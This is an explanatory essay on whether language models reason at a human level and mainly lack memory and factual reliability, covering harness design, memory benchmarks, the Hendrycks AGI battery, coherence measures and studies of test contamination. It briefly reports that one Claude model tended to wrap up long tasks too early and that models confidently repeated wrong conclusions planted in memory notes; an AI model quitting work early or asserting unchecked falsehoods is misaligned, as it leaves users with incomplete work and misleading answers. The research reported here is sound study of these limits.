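# Do language models reason at a human level, and are memory and factual reliability what they still lack?

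## What is the claim, and what does it assume about how language models work?

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict text, and then usually train further to follow instructions and reason step by step. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The best models now match or beat educated adults on many tests of knowledge and reasoning. But they retain very little new information after training, and they sometimes state falsehoods with confidence. Some researchers conclude that these models have largely reached about the human level of reasoning, and that they mainly lack the memory and factual reliability needed for artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with roughly the breadth and level of human cognitive ability). Others think the test scores overstate how well the models reason, or that a system can be generally intelligent without better memory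 and factual reliability.

Two events in July 2026 show the mixture. The first concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is that if a polynomial function moves the points of a space around, and a quantity called its Jacobian determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, then another polynomial function can undo the movement. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* (2026) traces the conjecture to 1884 and its current form to 1939. On July 19 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, used Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 to find a three-dimensional function that violates it. Anyone can check by hand that the function's determinant is −2 everywhere and that it sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to the same point, which means no function can undo it.

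A couple of days later, Cook (2026), in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, described asking Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found. Claude replied that "no counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture has been found" and asked for a source. Cook does not say which version of Claude answered, or whether it could search the web. Most likely, the model's training text ended before July, and nothing from Alpöge's session had reached it. Such gaps are normal given how these systems work.

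### Training, use, and where a fact can be

In training, a program shows the network a stretch of text with the last word missing. The network assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary, and the program then adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, to raise the probability of the word that actually came next. Melanie Mitchell, a scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, gives an example in *Jagged Intelligence* (The Yale Review, 2026): after "The professor gave the student a lower grade than he…", the network should rate "deserved" as likely and "grapes" as unlikely. After training on a vast body of text, the weights encode a great deal of grammar, fact and technique. OpenAI's GPT-3 had about 175 billion weights. Further training, based partly on human workers' choices of the best of several replies, teaches the model to hold a conversation, write code and work through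 hard problems.

After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed. The model then works as a function from input to output, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls "memory-less between calls". Developers do release new versions, but a conversation does not itself change the model that answers the next one.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. Developers measure it in tokens, pieces of text about four characters long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the window of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, as 128,000 tokens, or about 95,000 words, the length of a longish novel. A chat seems continuous because the software around the model feeds the earlier exchange back in with each new message, but the window empties when the session ends.

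Step-by-step reasoning happens in the same window. The model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and each new step can draw on the earlier ones, much as a person uses scratch paper. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, attribute models' gold-medal scores at the mathematics and informatics olympiads to hours of this kind of work. But the model loses these steps when the window is cleared. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes this as a weakness because current systems "reason primarily over generated traces rather than stable internal commitments".

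The harness is the software around the model. It feeds the model its inputs, stores its notes or history, and carries out its actions, such as running a program. The harness matters a good deal on large jobs. In a 2026 post on the Riemann zeta function, Anthropic describes how a staff member who is not a mathematician asked an unreleased Claude model to attempt the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where that function equals zero. The attempt failed, but the model did prove that at least 67.2% of the zeros lie where the hypothesis predicts, up from the previous best of 41.6%. It got there after 650 fruitless ideas, followed by a day and a half of coordinating about 60 subagents (separate runs of the model, working on parts of the job). The two sessions produced 31 million tokens of output, about 240 times what GPT-4o's window could hold, so a lot of the work had to pass through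 scripts, files and reports between subagents.

When a job outgrows the context window, the harness can shorten the history. Compaction replaces the earlier part of a session with a summary and continues the same run. A context reset clears the window and starts a new run with a handover note. An Anthropic engineer, writing about harness design for long-running applications, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up its work too early as the window filled, and that resets fixed this but compaction alone did not. With the later Opus 4.5, the tendency mostly disappeared and the engineer stopped using resets. Some apparent limits of language models are therefore limits of one model in one harness, and the next release may remove them.

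A fact, then, can be in the weights, in the context window, or in a store outside the model. The fact that the Jacobian conjecture is false, for example, enters the weights once developers train a model on text from after July 2026. Cook could have put it in the window by pasting Alpöge's function into his question, and the model would have had it until the session closed. An application could also have saved it as a note in an outside store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes such a store, where memories are files that developers can export, redact or roll back, and a log records which agent and session each one came from. For the note to help, the harness has to find it and load it into the window at the right moment, and the model has to use it.

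### Forgetting, failing to learn, and stating falsehoods

Talk of a model's "memory problem" tends to run together failures that have different causes and different remedies.

One of them is forgetting between sessions. VentureBeat quoted Anthropic in 2025 on the problem this causes for long projects: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before." Kwon (2026), in *Reclaim Evaluation*, measured the effect in the game Battleship. Without a record of its own earlier shots, a model fired again at squares it had already tried 77% to 91% of the time, and its hit rate fell sharply. The remedy for this kind of failure is to write the shots down and show the model the list.

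Learning from experience requires more than that. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists it separately from lost context, because an agent that treats every task as its first will repeat old mistakes and cannot reuse a strategy that worked. *Why Bother Me Again?* (2026), a benchmark for personal assistants, gives some reason to doubt that good notes would solve both problems. It told models exactly which preference a user held, so they had nothing to remember, yet some replies still followed the model's default. One model correctly chose to hide its reasons, then added a section headed "Why that day:" that listed three. The result is narrow because it concerns habits of manner rather than skills, but it shows that a model can have a piece of information without having changed because of it. Continual learning is the term for changing in response to information in a way that lasts and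 does not damage earlier knowledge.

A model can hallucinate, or present a false statement as fact, without having forgotten anything. It may never have learned the fact, or it may have the fact in its weights but fail to recall (retrieve) it. It helps if the model is calibrated, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right, and if it abstains, or declines to answer, when it does not know.

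Kwon's main experiment shows that giving a model more memory can make it less truthful. In one of its problems, a customer buys 7 notebooks at $4 and 9 pens at $2, and Kwon plants the claim that the pens come to $27, which makes the total $55 instead of $46. A short note then replaces the conversation, and a later message points to the error without giving the answer. When the note held only the wrong conclusion, four of the eight models confidently repeated it, though they abstained when their memory was empty. The OpenAI and Anthropic models abstained in both conditions until Kwon required them to fill in a field that offered no way to decline. They then entered the wrong value 72% to 100% of the time with the note, and never with an empty memory. Notes that kept the prices and quantities let the models redo the sum. These are small artificial problems, although Kwon found the same pattern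 in three memory systems already in use.

Cook's exchange falls under two of these headings. The model didn't know the news, which is a matter of learning after training, and it flatly denied the news, which is a matter of calibration, though it did at least ask for a source.

### An old list of gaps

In March 2023, Bubeck, Chandrasekaran, Eldan and colleagues at Microsoft Research, who had early access to OpenAI's GPT-4, published *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. They tried the model on tasks from mathematics, programming, medicine, law, psychology and other fields, judged its performance strikingly close to the human level, and suggested that one could reasonably view it as an early and still incomplete AGI. Their list of what it lacked included calibration, long-term memory and continual learning, but also planning ahead and conceptual leaps, so the list went beyond memory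 and factual reliability.

One of OpenAI's models helped to reach a result on an 80-year-old problem of Paul Erdős. Bubeck, by then at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that the prospect of such a result would have seemed laughable even "a month ago", according to Smithsonian Magazine. In November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself, which he found with Claude, according to Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies the 17 million lines of computer-checkable proof as correct.

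After that, conceptual leaps are hard to keep on the list, at least for mathematics. The entries on memory have held up better. In August 2026, *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* still named persistent memory, and learning and adaptation, among the core capabilities that current systems lack.

### The argument and its opponents

The present-day claim is easier to assess as an argument with its premises laid out:

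1. On a wide range of tests, current models score at or above the level of educated adults.
2. Those scores reflect general reasoning: the models draw correct conclusions, across many subjects, on problems whose solutions they had not learned beforehand.
3. The failures that remain, and that keep the models short of general intelligence, come mainly from missing memory and unreliable facts.
4. Developers can add those parts to models of the present kind.

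If all four hold, AGI is a few additions away. Call this the missing-parts view.

Khoja and Hiscott defend a version of this claim. Adam Khoja co-wrote *A Definition of AGI* (2025), a paper led by Dan Hendrycks that scores models on tests of ten human abilities. Khoja and Hiscott estimate how large an advance would close each gap between models and humans. They think hallucination needs only "business-as-usual" engineering, partly because some companies' models already hallucinate far less than others. They expect continual learning to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models of 2024, though probably not one that would remake the field. They also list vision as a gap, so their view includes a few gaps besides memory and factual reliability. Khoja gives even odds that a company will release a model scoring above 95% on the paper's tests by the end of 2028.

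Khoja and Hiscott's discussion of visual puzzles shows how one might argue for premise 3. Models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a reasoning test made of pictures. When the top models are given the same puzzles in words, they gain 15 to 40 points, which puts them above most people. The logic of the puzzles is the same in both versions, so Khoja and Hiscott attribute the failure to perception. A defender of the missing-parts view needs similar results for memory and for facts, showing that scores on the same problems rise to the human level once the missing part is supplied.

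People who hold the shallow-reasoning view reject premise 2. Mitchell accepts the olympiad medals but replies that a high score can come from test questions in the training data (contamination), or from cues unrelated to the skill being tested. For example, a 2018 network classified skin lesions accurately in part because photographs of malignant ones more often had a ruler in them. She also quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "These models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." If he is right, premise 3 is also false, since some of the remaining failures would be failures of reasoning that more memory would not fix. The new proofs are hard to explain by contamination, because nobody can train a model on a proof that does not exist yet. They are weaker evidence against Sutskever's claim, because mathematics allows an exact check on a finished proof, and success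 there may not carry over to subjects without one.

People who hold the already-general view accept the first two premises but reject the assumption in premise 3 that a system with poor memory and unreliable factual knowledge falls short of general intelligence. People with severe amnesia can still reason, and everybody misremembers. On this view, premise 4 is about making models more useful and has no bearing on whether AGI is already here.

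The claim may also be wrong to treat reasoning and memory as separate parts. *Position* (2026) argues that explicit memory of the kind the human hippocampus supports is the cornerstone of AGI, and that long-term planning and symbolic reasoning rely heavily on it. If so, we can't consider reasoning solved while memory is still lacking. The zeta function result is evidence against a strong form of this view, since a model did a great deal of symbolic reasoning there without any hippocampus-like system in its weights. One could reply that the files and scripts in the harness were doing the hippocampus's job.

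Some people who accept the diagnosis still doubt premise 4. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) agrees that continual learning is a primary bottleneck, and says memory stores and harnesses are rapidly approaching the ceiling of what a general assistant can do. But it puts AGI "a considerable distance away" and predicts that longer context, larger memory or more skills will not close that distance on their own. *A Definition of AGI* similarly treats long context windows and web search as workarounds that mask the gap. Whether the premise holds therefore depends heavily on what counts as adding the missing part. Commercial products already include harnesses that load notes into the context window, but Khoja and Hiscott suspect that a real solution will require durable updates to the weights.

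## What does a battery of human cognitive tests show is missing?

Whether models mainly lack memory and factual reliability depends on what else they lack. The most detailed inventory so far is in *A Definition of AGI*, where Hendrycks and his co-authors define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated adult. They turned this definition into a set of tests scored out of 100, where 100 means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and its GPT-5, from August 2025, scored 57.

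### Ten abilities, ten points each

The tests follow Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed over decades using factor analysis. This method uses many people's scores on many tests to find tests on which the same people tend to do well. If people who are good at number series are usually good at picture puzzles too, psychologists attribute both results to one underlying ability. CHC theory has three levels: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as processing speed in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities such as induction at the bottom. Nearly all major individually administered intelligence tests have drawn on it since around 2000. Kevin McGrew, who wrote several of the standard accounts of the theory, is one of Hendrycks's co-authors.

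The authors picked ten broad abilities and gave each of them 10 points.

| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 | Where GPT-5 lost points |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 | Culture 1 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 | None |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 | None |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 | Induction 2, adaptation 1 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 | Visual 3, auditory 2, mixed 1 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 | All 10 |
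| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 | Hallucination 4, fluency 2 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 | Perception 2, reasoning 2, generation 1, scanning 1 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 | Speech sounds 1, voice 1, rhythm 1, musical judgement 1 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 | Seven of ten timed tasks |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** | **43** |

Each ability divides into smaller ones worth a few points each, with sample questions and often a pass mark. For deduction, a model earns 2 points if it reaches 86%, the human level, on a published set of logic puzzles called LogiQA 2.0. For adaptation, it takes the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which it must work out an unstated sorting rule from being told "right" or "wrong", and the rule then changes without warning. A model that makes fewer than 15 errors earns the point. Graders are also supposed to reword questions or try similar ones, in case the model has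 memorised the test. A good score on a published dataset is usually treated as necessary but not sufficient, because the aim is to find out whether the model can do the task the dataset represents.

Scores move in jumps because a model gets credit only when it reaches the pass mark. On part of SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning, Khoja and Hiscott report 43.8% for GPT-4o, 70.8% for GPT-5 and 88.9% for the average person. The pass mark is 80%, so GPT-5 got no credit for closing more than half the gap between GPT-4o and the average person. A model with a zero in the table fell short of the pass mark but may still have considerable ability.

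### What the memory and hallucination items ask

The memory storage items test whether a model retains new information. The grader gives it something to remember, exposes it to 48 hours' or a week's worth of other experiences, and then tests its recall in a new session with external tools switched off. Four points are for linking pieces of information. For example, the model might be introduced to several fictional people and later have to identify the botanist, or be taught a named cipher and later have to encrypt a message with it. It might also be told that a user's weight has changed from 155 to 160 pounds, and have to use the new figure when the user asks for a body mass index a week later. Three points are for remembering the gist of stories, films and past conversations, including a new 3,000-word short story with interlocking plots. The last three are for exact recall of items such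 as a limerick, a phone number or a circuit diagram.

GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero on all of these. Their scores are little evidence of how intelligent either model is, because a model with fixed weights and an empty context window has nowhere to store the botanist's name. A notes file in the harness could store it, but it is unclear whether the rules allow one, since their only example of a forbidden tool is internet search.

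Most of the hallucination items are questions with false premises. One asks for the context of Winston Churchill's 1961 inaugural address, in which he supposedly said "Ask not what your country can do for you". Another asks what strategy won Napoleon his South African campaign. A model should reply that Churchill gave no such address and that Napoleon never fought in South Africa. To earn the 4 points, it must also hallucinate on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, without looking anything up. Khoja and Hiscott put GPT-5's hallucination rate above 30%, and those of Anthropic's models of the time much closer to the human level.

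Some of these standards are high for a person too. One item requires recalling at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days, with at least 90% of the answers correct. Many graduates would fail that without rehearsing the list. The paper acknowledges that 100 points describes someone who has mastered everything on the battery, which is more than having a degree.

### Memory and facts are a third of the gap

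GPT-5 was missing 43 points. Memory storage accounts for 10 of them and hallucination for 4, together about a third. With perfect scores on both, GPT-5 would have scored 71, still 29 points short of AGI on this definition. So the missing-parts view is wrong about the battery as a whole if it means that memory and factual reliability are most of what models lack.

The other 29 points are less varied than they look in the table. Eighteen are for seeing and hearing: 6 for visual processing, 4 for auditory processing, 6 for holding images and sounds in working memory, and 2 for induction puzzles presented as pictures. Seven are for speed, on tasks such as reacting to a signal or drawing circles with a mouse. Two are for fluency, probably in naming objects in a live slideshow and drawing designs against the clock. Even GPT-4, which could not see or draw, earned the other four fluency points. One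 is for culture, where half the marks depend on recognising things like faces and tunes. The last is for adaptation, which is tested by card sorting.

If we exclude sight, hearing and speed, GPT-5 lacked memory storage, factual reliability and one point for card sorting. That is very close to the missing-parts view. A defender of that view could argue that the exclusions are fair because people who are blind, deaf or slow at mental tasks still have general intelligence.

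I would not let the defender have all 18 perceptual points so easily, though.

Some are for tasks such as mentally folding a flat pattern into a cube, which takes reasoning as well as sight. Khoja and Hiscott have two pieces of evidence that the fault lies in perception. First, models do better on Raven's matrices when they get the puzzles in words. Second, models did much worse on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from coloured grids, when an engineer enlarged the grids without changing their logic. People would hardly notice the change. But a critic could take the second result as a sign of brittle reasoning, and neither experiment covers mental folding, rotation or judging whether a filmed event is physically possible.

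The battery's results therefore fit a broader version of the missing-parts view, in which models fall short on perception and speed as well as memory and facts. They give less support to the premise that the models' scores reflect general reasoning, because the 7 points for on-the-spot reasoning come largely from the kind of test whose interpretation is disputed.

### How much should one zero count?

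Adding up points lets a strength make up for a weakness. A model with full marks on nine abilities and none on memory storage would score 90, though it would forget every conversation. For this reason, Hendrycks and his co-authors call the total potentially misleading and recommend publishing the ten separate scores with it.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different kind of average. His argument is that abilities depend on one another: reasoning needs working memory, and learning needs durable storage, so a very weak ability should hold down the total as a weak part holds down a machine. He uses a family of averages called generalised means. For ten scores x₁ to x₁₀, written as fractions of full marks, the formula is

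M(p) = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₀ᵖ) / 10)^(1/p)

The formula raises each score to the power p, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/p. With p = 1, this is the ordinary average. As p falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at p = 0, but its limit there is the geometric mean, the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, which is zero if any score is zero. At p = −1 it gives the harmonic mean, the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals. A score near zero has a very large reciprocal, so it pulls this mean close to zero. Fourati replaces each zero with one millionth to avoid dividing by zero, calculates the mean for every p from −1 to 1, and averages the results.

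GPT-4 comes out at 7% and GPT-5 at 24%. Fourati started from a total of 58 for GPT-5, and the ten scores in the table above, which add up to 57, give about 23%. Here are the two ways of averaging, applied to those scores and to some altered versions of them:

| Profile | Ordinary average | Coherence measure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 as graded | 57 | 23 |
| GPT-5 with 3 points for memory storage | 60 | 54 |
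| GPT-5 with full marks for memory storage and hallucination | 71 | 65 |
| Full marks on everything except memory storage | 90 | 38 |

Three points of memory storage add three points to the ordinary average but 31 to Fourati's coherence measure. On that measure, a model that could do everything except store memories would rank below a version of GPT-5 that could store a few. Anyone who accepts the measure should find the missing-parts view much more convincing, because giving GPT-5 memory and reliable facts raises its score from 23 to 65.

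The coherence measure is very sensitive to choices that have nothing to do with the model. If the floor for a zero is 1% of full marks instead of one millionth, GPT-5 scores about 36. How the abilities are divided matters even more. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026) lists long-term storage and retrieval as one broad ability in CHC theory, while Hendrycks and his co-authors have two. If the two are merged, GPT-5 has 4 points out of 20 for memory, so the zero disappears and the coherence measure rises to about 54.

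Fourati's own calculations have the same problem within a single ability. When he applies a weighted geometric mean inside on-the-spot reasoning, GPT-5's score falls from 70% to 19% because it failed the single point for adaptation. The drop seems to show that the method gives a low score to any ability divided finely enough to contain a zero, more than it supports his conclusion that the original score was inflated.

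Fourati also notes that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a harder version of the grid puzzles, where two settings of the model scored about 18% and 10%. But percentages on unrelated scales can easily be similar, and ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test memory over days. Fourati is right that an ordinary average can hide a disabling weakness, though the list of ten scores shows the weakness just as well without the arbitrary floor.

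### Do tests made for people work on machines?

The CHC approach takes its theory from psychology and fixes its ten areas in advance, so nobody can drop an area after seeing a model do badly on it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an assessment of rival definitions of AGI, credits the approach with this advantage. It also distinguishes the theory, which originated independently of AI, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify a result. Hendrycks and his co-authors made those decisions, which are open to argument.

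The battery weights its ten broad abilities equally, at 10% each. In people, on-the-spot reasoning predicts performance on many other tests, which would be a reason to give it more weight. The paper keeps the weights equal because that correlation may not hold for machines, and it describes this choice as a way of staying agnostic. That is reasonable, but equal weighting has some odd results. Rhythm and musical judgement together count as much as deduction, and speed counts as much as all of memory storage. Someone who cared mainly about office work could defend quite different weights and get a very different total.

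Grading also takes judgement. The authors say that people can test a model themselves and decide whether someone else's grades are reasonable. This makes the definition harder to game than a fixed dataset, but two careful graders may disagree by several points. The authors also did not give the whole battery to a sample of adults. One sample item for visual generation, which is worth 3 points, is to make a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish. Few well-educated adults could do this from memory with any tool. The authors admit that making images is a direct computation for a machine and a different skill for a person, but they include it as a stand-in for imagination.

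A deeper problem is that abilities found by comparing people may not exist in machines. Since Charles Spearman's work in 1904, psychologists have known that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. A single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in people's scores. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, looked for the same pattern in language models, treating models as the test-takers and benchmarks as the tests. For 19 models on five benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, coding and science, one factor accounted for 90% of the differences in scores.

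That result may have more ordinary explanations than a very strong form of general intelligence. Later models are better at nearly everything, so scores on any two benchmarks will rise together over time. When Krakauer removed a steady trend by release date, the share of variation explained by one factor fell to 77%. Models also learn from much of the same text, and companies work to improve their scores on known benchmarks. His samples are small, and he calls the results provisional. In the most recent group, which has only four models and includes the first reasoning models, one factor explained 64% of the variation on a set of four benchmarks, down from 92% for models of 2023 and early 2024.

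Krakauer also describes a larger study by Ilić and Gignac (2024), who compared 591 models on 12 benchmarks. One factor explained about 66% of the differences in scores. They concluded that the scores showed achievement rather than intelligence. The scores resembled what psychologists call crystallised ability, the knowledge and skill a person has built up, and showed little of the fluid ability to solve new kinds of problem. This supports the shallow-reasoning view, but it cannot settle the matter for reasoning models that came after the study.

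Even a strong general factor among text benchmarks would not be evidence about memory, because none of Krakauer's five main benchmarks tests whether a model can remember anything from an earlier session, or whether it can see or hear. The ten-ability battery does test these, and GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and zero for memory storage. In people the two usually go together, and a good mathematician who could not remember yesterday would be considered ill. In a machine, a high score on one ability is weak evidence about the others, so each has to be tested directly.

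Psychologists also disagree about what the general factor is in people. It could be a real capacity that all mental work draws on. But Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests will also correlate if they use overlapping samples of many small processes, with no single capacity behind them. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare intelligence to an engine's horsepower and refer readers to published critics of CHC theory. If Thomson's account is right, the engine comparison fails for people as well as machines. The battery would still be useful as a checklist of what an educated adult can do, which is its best use.

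### Google DeepMind's alternative

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose a rival checklist in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). They think earlier efforts, including Hendrycks's, cover too little of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. Their ten faculties include learning, attention, social cognition and metacognition, the ability to monitor and control one's own thinking. They do not count mathematics or reading as distinct faculties, and they measure speed separately because it depends partly on hardware.

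They propose giving the same private tests, under the same conditions, to AI systems and to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. The results would show where each system falls in the human range for each of the ten faculties. A system that beat the median person on all ten would do at least as well as half the sample on each. If it fell below the median on any of them, it would probably struggle with some real work. This method keeps strengths from offsetting weaknesses and uses people's actual scores instead of pass marks set by experts.

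The proposal by Burnell and colleagues also treats memory differently, because it would test the whole system, including its built-in tools. They chose this because companies often do not disclose how the parts fit together and customers use them as a unit. A notes file that came with the product would therefore count. They acknowledge that if a system can search the internet during a history test, the test no longer measures what the system remembers. Their partial solution is to give the people in the comparison the same tools.

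The battery is still a plan. The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems, and the authors say that existing benchmarks leave large gaps in learning, attention, metacognition and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a competition with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of those four abilities and of executive functions such as planning. Learning from experience, one of the abilities central to the missing-parts view, was therefore among those with the poorest tests.

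### How hard are the missing points to get?

Khoja and Hiscott think memory storage is the only gap that requires a breakthrough. They think ordinary research and engineering can close all the others, including sight, hearing and speed.

Khoja and Hiscott's case is stronger for some gaps than for others. On hearing, they point out that Sesame AI, a startup, had far better voice models than the leading companies, which suggests that the big companies had other priorities rather than that they lacked the know-how. On spatial memory, scores on a test called MindCube rose from 38.8% with GPT-4o to 59.7% with GPT-5, although the pass mark for the battery's version of the test is 90%. They have much less evidence on intuitive physics. The best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically possible, and Khoja and Hiscott simply expect general progress to help.

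Khoja gives a 50% chance that a model will total above 95 by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A model would have to solve most of the storage problem to score that high, because full marks on the other nine abilities add up to only 90. It would also need nearly all the points for sight, hearing and speed. The forecast is Khoja's own judgement about a battery he co-authored, and it depends most on the breakthrough whose timing he and Hiscott consider least certain.

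GPT-5's scores are out of date, but in August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* project page still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the battery has no official total for any of the models that produced this year's mathematical results. The research group Epoch AI keeps a general index of model capability, on which GPT-4 scores 126, Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) scores 153 and Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) scores 162. Newer models have probably gained some of the 43 points GPT-5 missed, most likely among those that Khoja and Hiscott classed as ordinary engineering problems, but a general index cannot show which. Any model with fixed weights and a cleared context window will score zero for memory storage, as GPT-5 did, unless the grader lets it keep notes.

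## Do high scores on reasoning tests reflect reasoning or familiarity with the tests?

Most of GPT-5's points for on-the-spot reasoning came from puzzles of well-known types. Someone who has worked through hundreds of puzzles of one type can often do the next one without much thought, and a language model has read far more worked examples than any person. Sometimes it has read the test itself. Mitchell writes in *The Yale Review* that GPT-4 did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training text ended, and much worse on later ones. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school pupils. Human contestants did better on the 2025 paper than on the 2024 one, but the models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions were in their training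 data.

Testing a model on new questions avoids contamination of this kind, but the model may still recognise the type of question and fill in a stock solution. To detect this, researchers take a problem the model can solve and change either its surface (names, numbers, wording) or its rules, while keeping the reasoning it requires. A model that reasons should score nearly as well on the changed problem. If its score falls a long way, the original score probably depended heavily on familiarity.

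### Same reasoning, different rules

Addition in base 9 follows the same procedure as ordinary addition, except that you carry at nine instead of ten. In ordinary arithmetic, 14 + 27 is 41, because 4 and 7 make eleven, which is one ten and one left over, so you write 1 and carry 1. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8 and the second column counts nines. Eleven is then one nine and two left over, so you write 2, carry 1, and get 42.

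In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 a thousand two-digit sums in each of several bases and asked it to think step by step. It got 98.2% right in base 10 and 38.6% in base 9. To check whether it had misunderstood the instruction, they also asked it for the next number after a given one in base 9, which it got right 90% of the time. On the sums, it did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rarely used. That pattern is hard to explain unless its accuracy depended heavily on practice with particular bases.

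Ten other tasks gave similar results. GPT-4 correctly judged whether a chess opening was legal 87.8% of the time, but only 53.6% when the knights and bishops swapped starting places. Guessing would give 50%. When Wu and colleagues told it that a Python-like language numbers list items from 1 instead of 0, its accuracy at working out what a program does fell from 73.5% to 24.8%. Its score on logic problems fell less, from 98.8% to 82.7%, when the premises were rewritten to contradict common sense.

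Wu and colleagues thought GPT-4 was both reasoning and reciting. It beat chance on most of the altered tasks, and in general the models that did best on the ordinary versions also did best on the altered ones. The drop in scores on the altered tasks may overstate how much GPT-4 recited, since an unfamiliar rule can make a task harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues expected people to cope given enough time, but they did not test any. When they showed GPT-4 sixteen worked sums in base 9, its accuracy rose to 88.4%. Sixteen examples can't cover the thousands of possible sums, so GPT-4 must have had most of the procedure already and failed to adapt it without examples.

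### Same rules, different wording

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made gentler changes. They took 100 word problems from GSM8K, a popular set of primary-school mathematics questions, and turned each one into a template with blanks for the names and numbers. Filling in the blanks gave 50 new versions of every question. They then made some versions harder by adding steps, and others longer by adding a remark with no bearing on the answer. Here are the scores of four of their 25 models, in per cent:

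| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

New names and numbers lowered the small model's score but barely changed GPT-4o's, while irrelevant remarks lowered every model's score. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating the steps of solutions in their training data, in which a remark like that usually calls for a subtraction.

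A more charitable explanation is that school problems seldom contain useless numbers, so a pupil who trusts the teacher will try to use all of them. But this doesn't excuse every error. In another problem, the task is to work out what Liam should pay now for some school supplies, given their current prices and the fact that prices were 10% lower last year. The correct answer is $291, but OpenAI's o1-preview took off 10% and gave last year's bill, $261.90.

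The claim about names and numbers has held up less well than the claim about irrelevant remarks. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the smaller models, using a statistical method that accounts for some questions being harder than others. They found a significant change in score for only eight. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, contrary to what Mirzadeh and colleagues had said, and when they corrected for this, the change was no longer significant for four of the eight. Larger numbers make the arithmetic harder, so lower scores may reflect arithmetic errors rather than bad reasoning. Copying learned patterns seemed the best explanation for only two models. However, a test built on 100 templates can miss a real effect, and Długosz and colleagues did not examine the irrelevant remarks.

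Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drop they found is not significant under the assumptions of an earlier statistical critique, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the characters are called, so any variation in results between versions counts against the model. This demanding standard treats a careless slip as evidence of not understanding.

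### Longer puzzles

*The Illusion of Thinking*, by several of the same researchers at Apple, tested models that reason step by step. Shojaee and colleagues gave the models four puzzles of adjustable size. In the best known, the Tower of Hanoi, you move a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so each extra disc roughly doubles the number of moves. The other three puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and restacking blocks.

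On small puzzles, ordinary models did as well as or better than reasoning models. Reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero, and as the reasoning models approached that point they began to write less, though they were well below their length limit. Shojaee and colleagues took this as evidence of a limit on how far such reasoning can scale.

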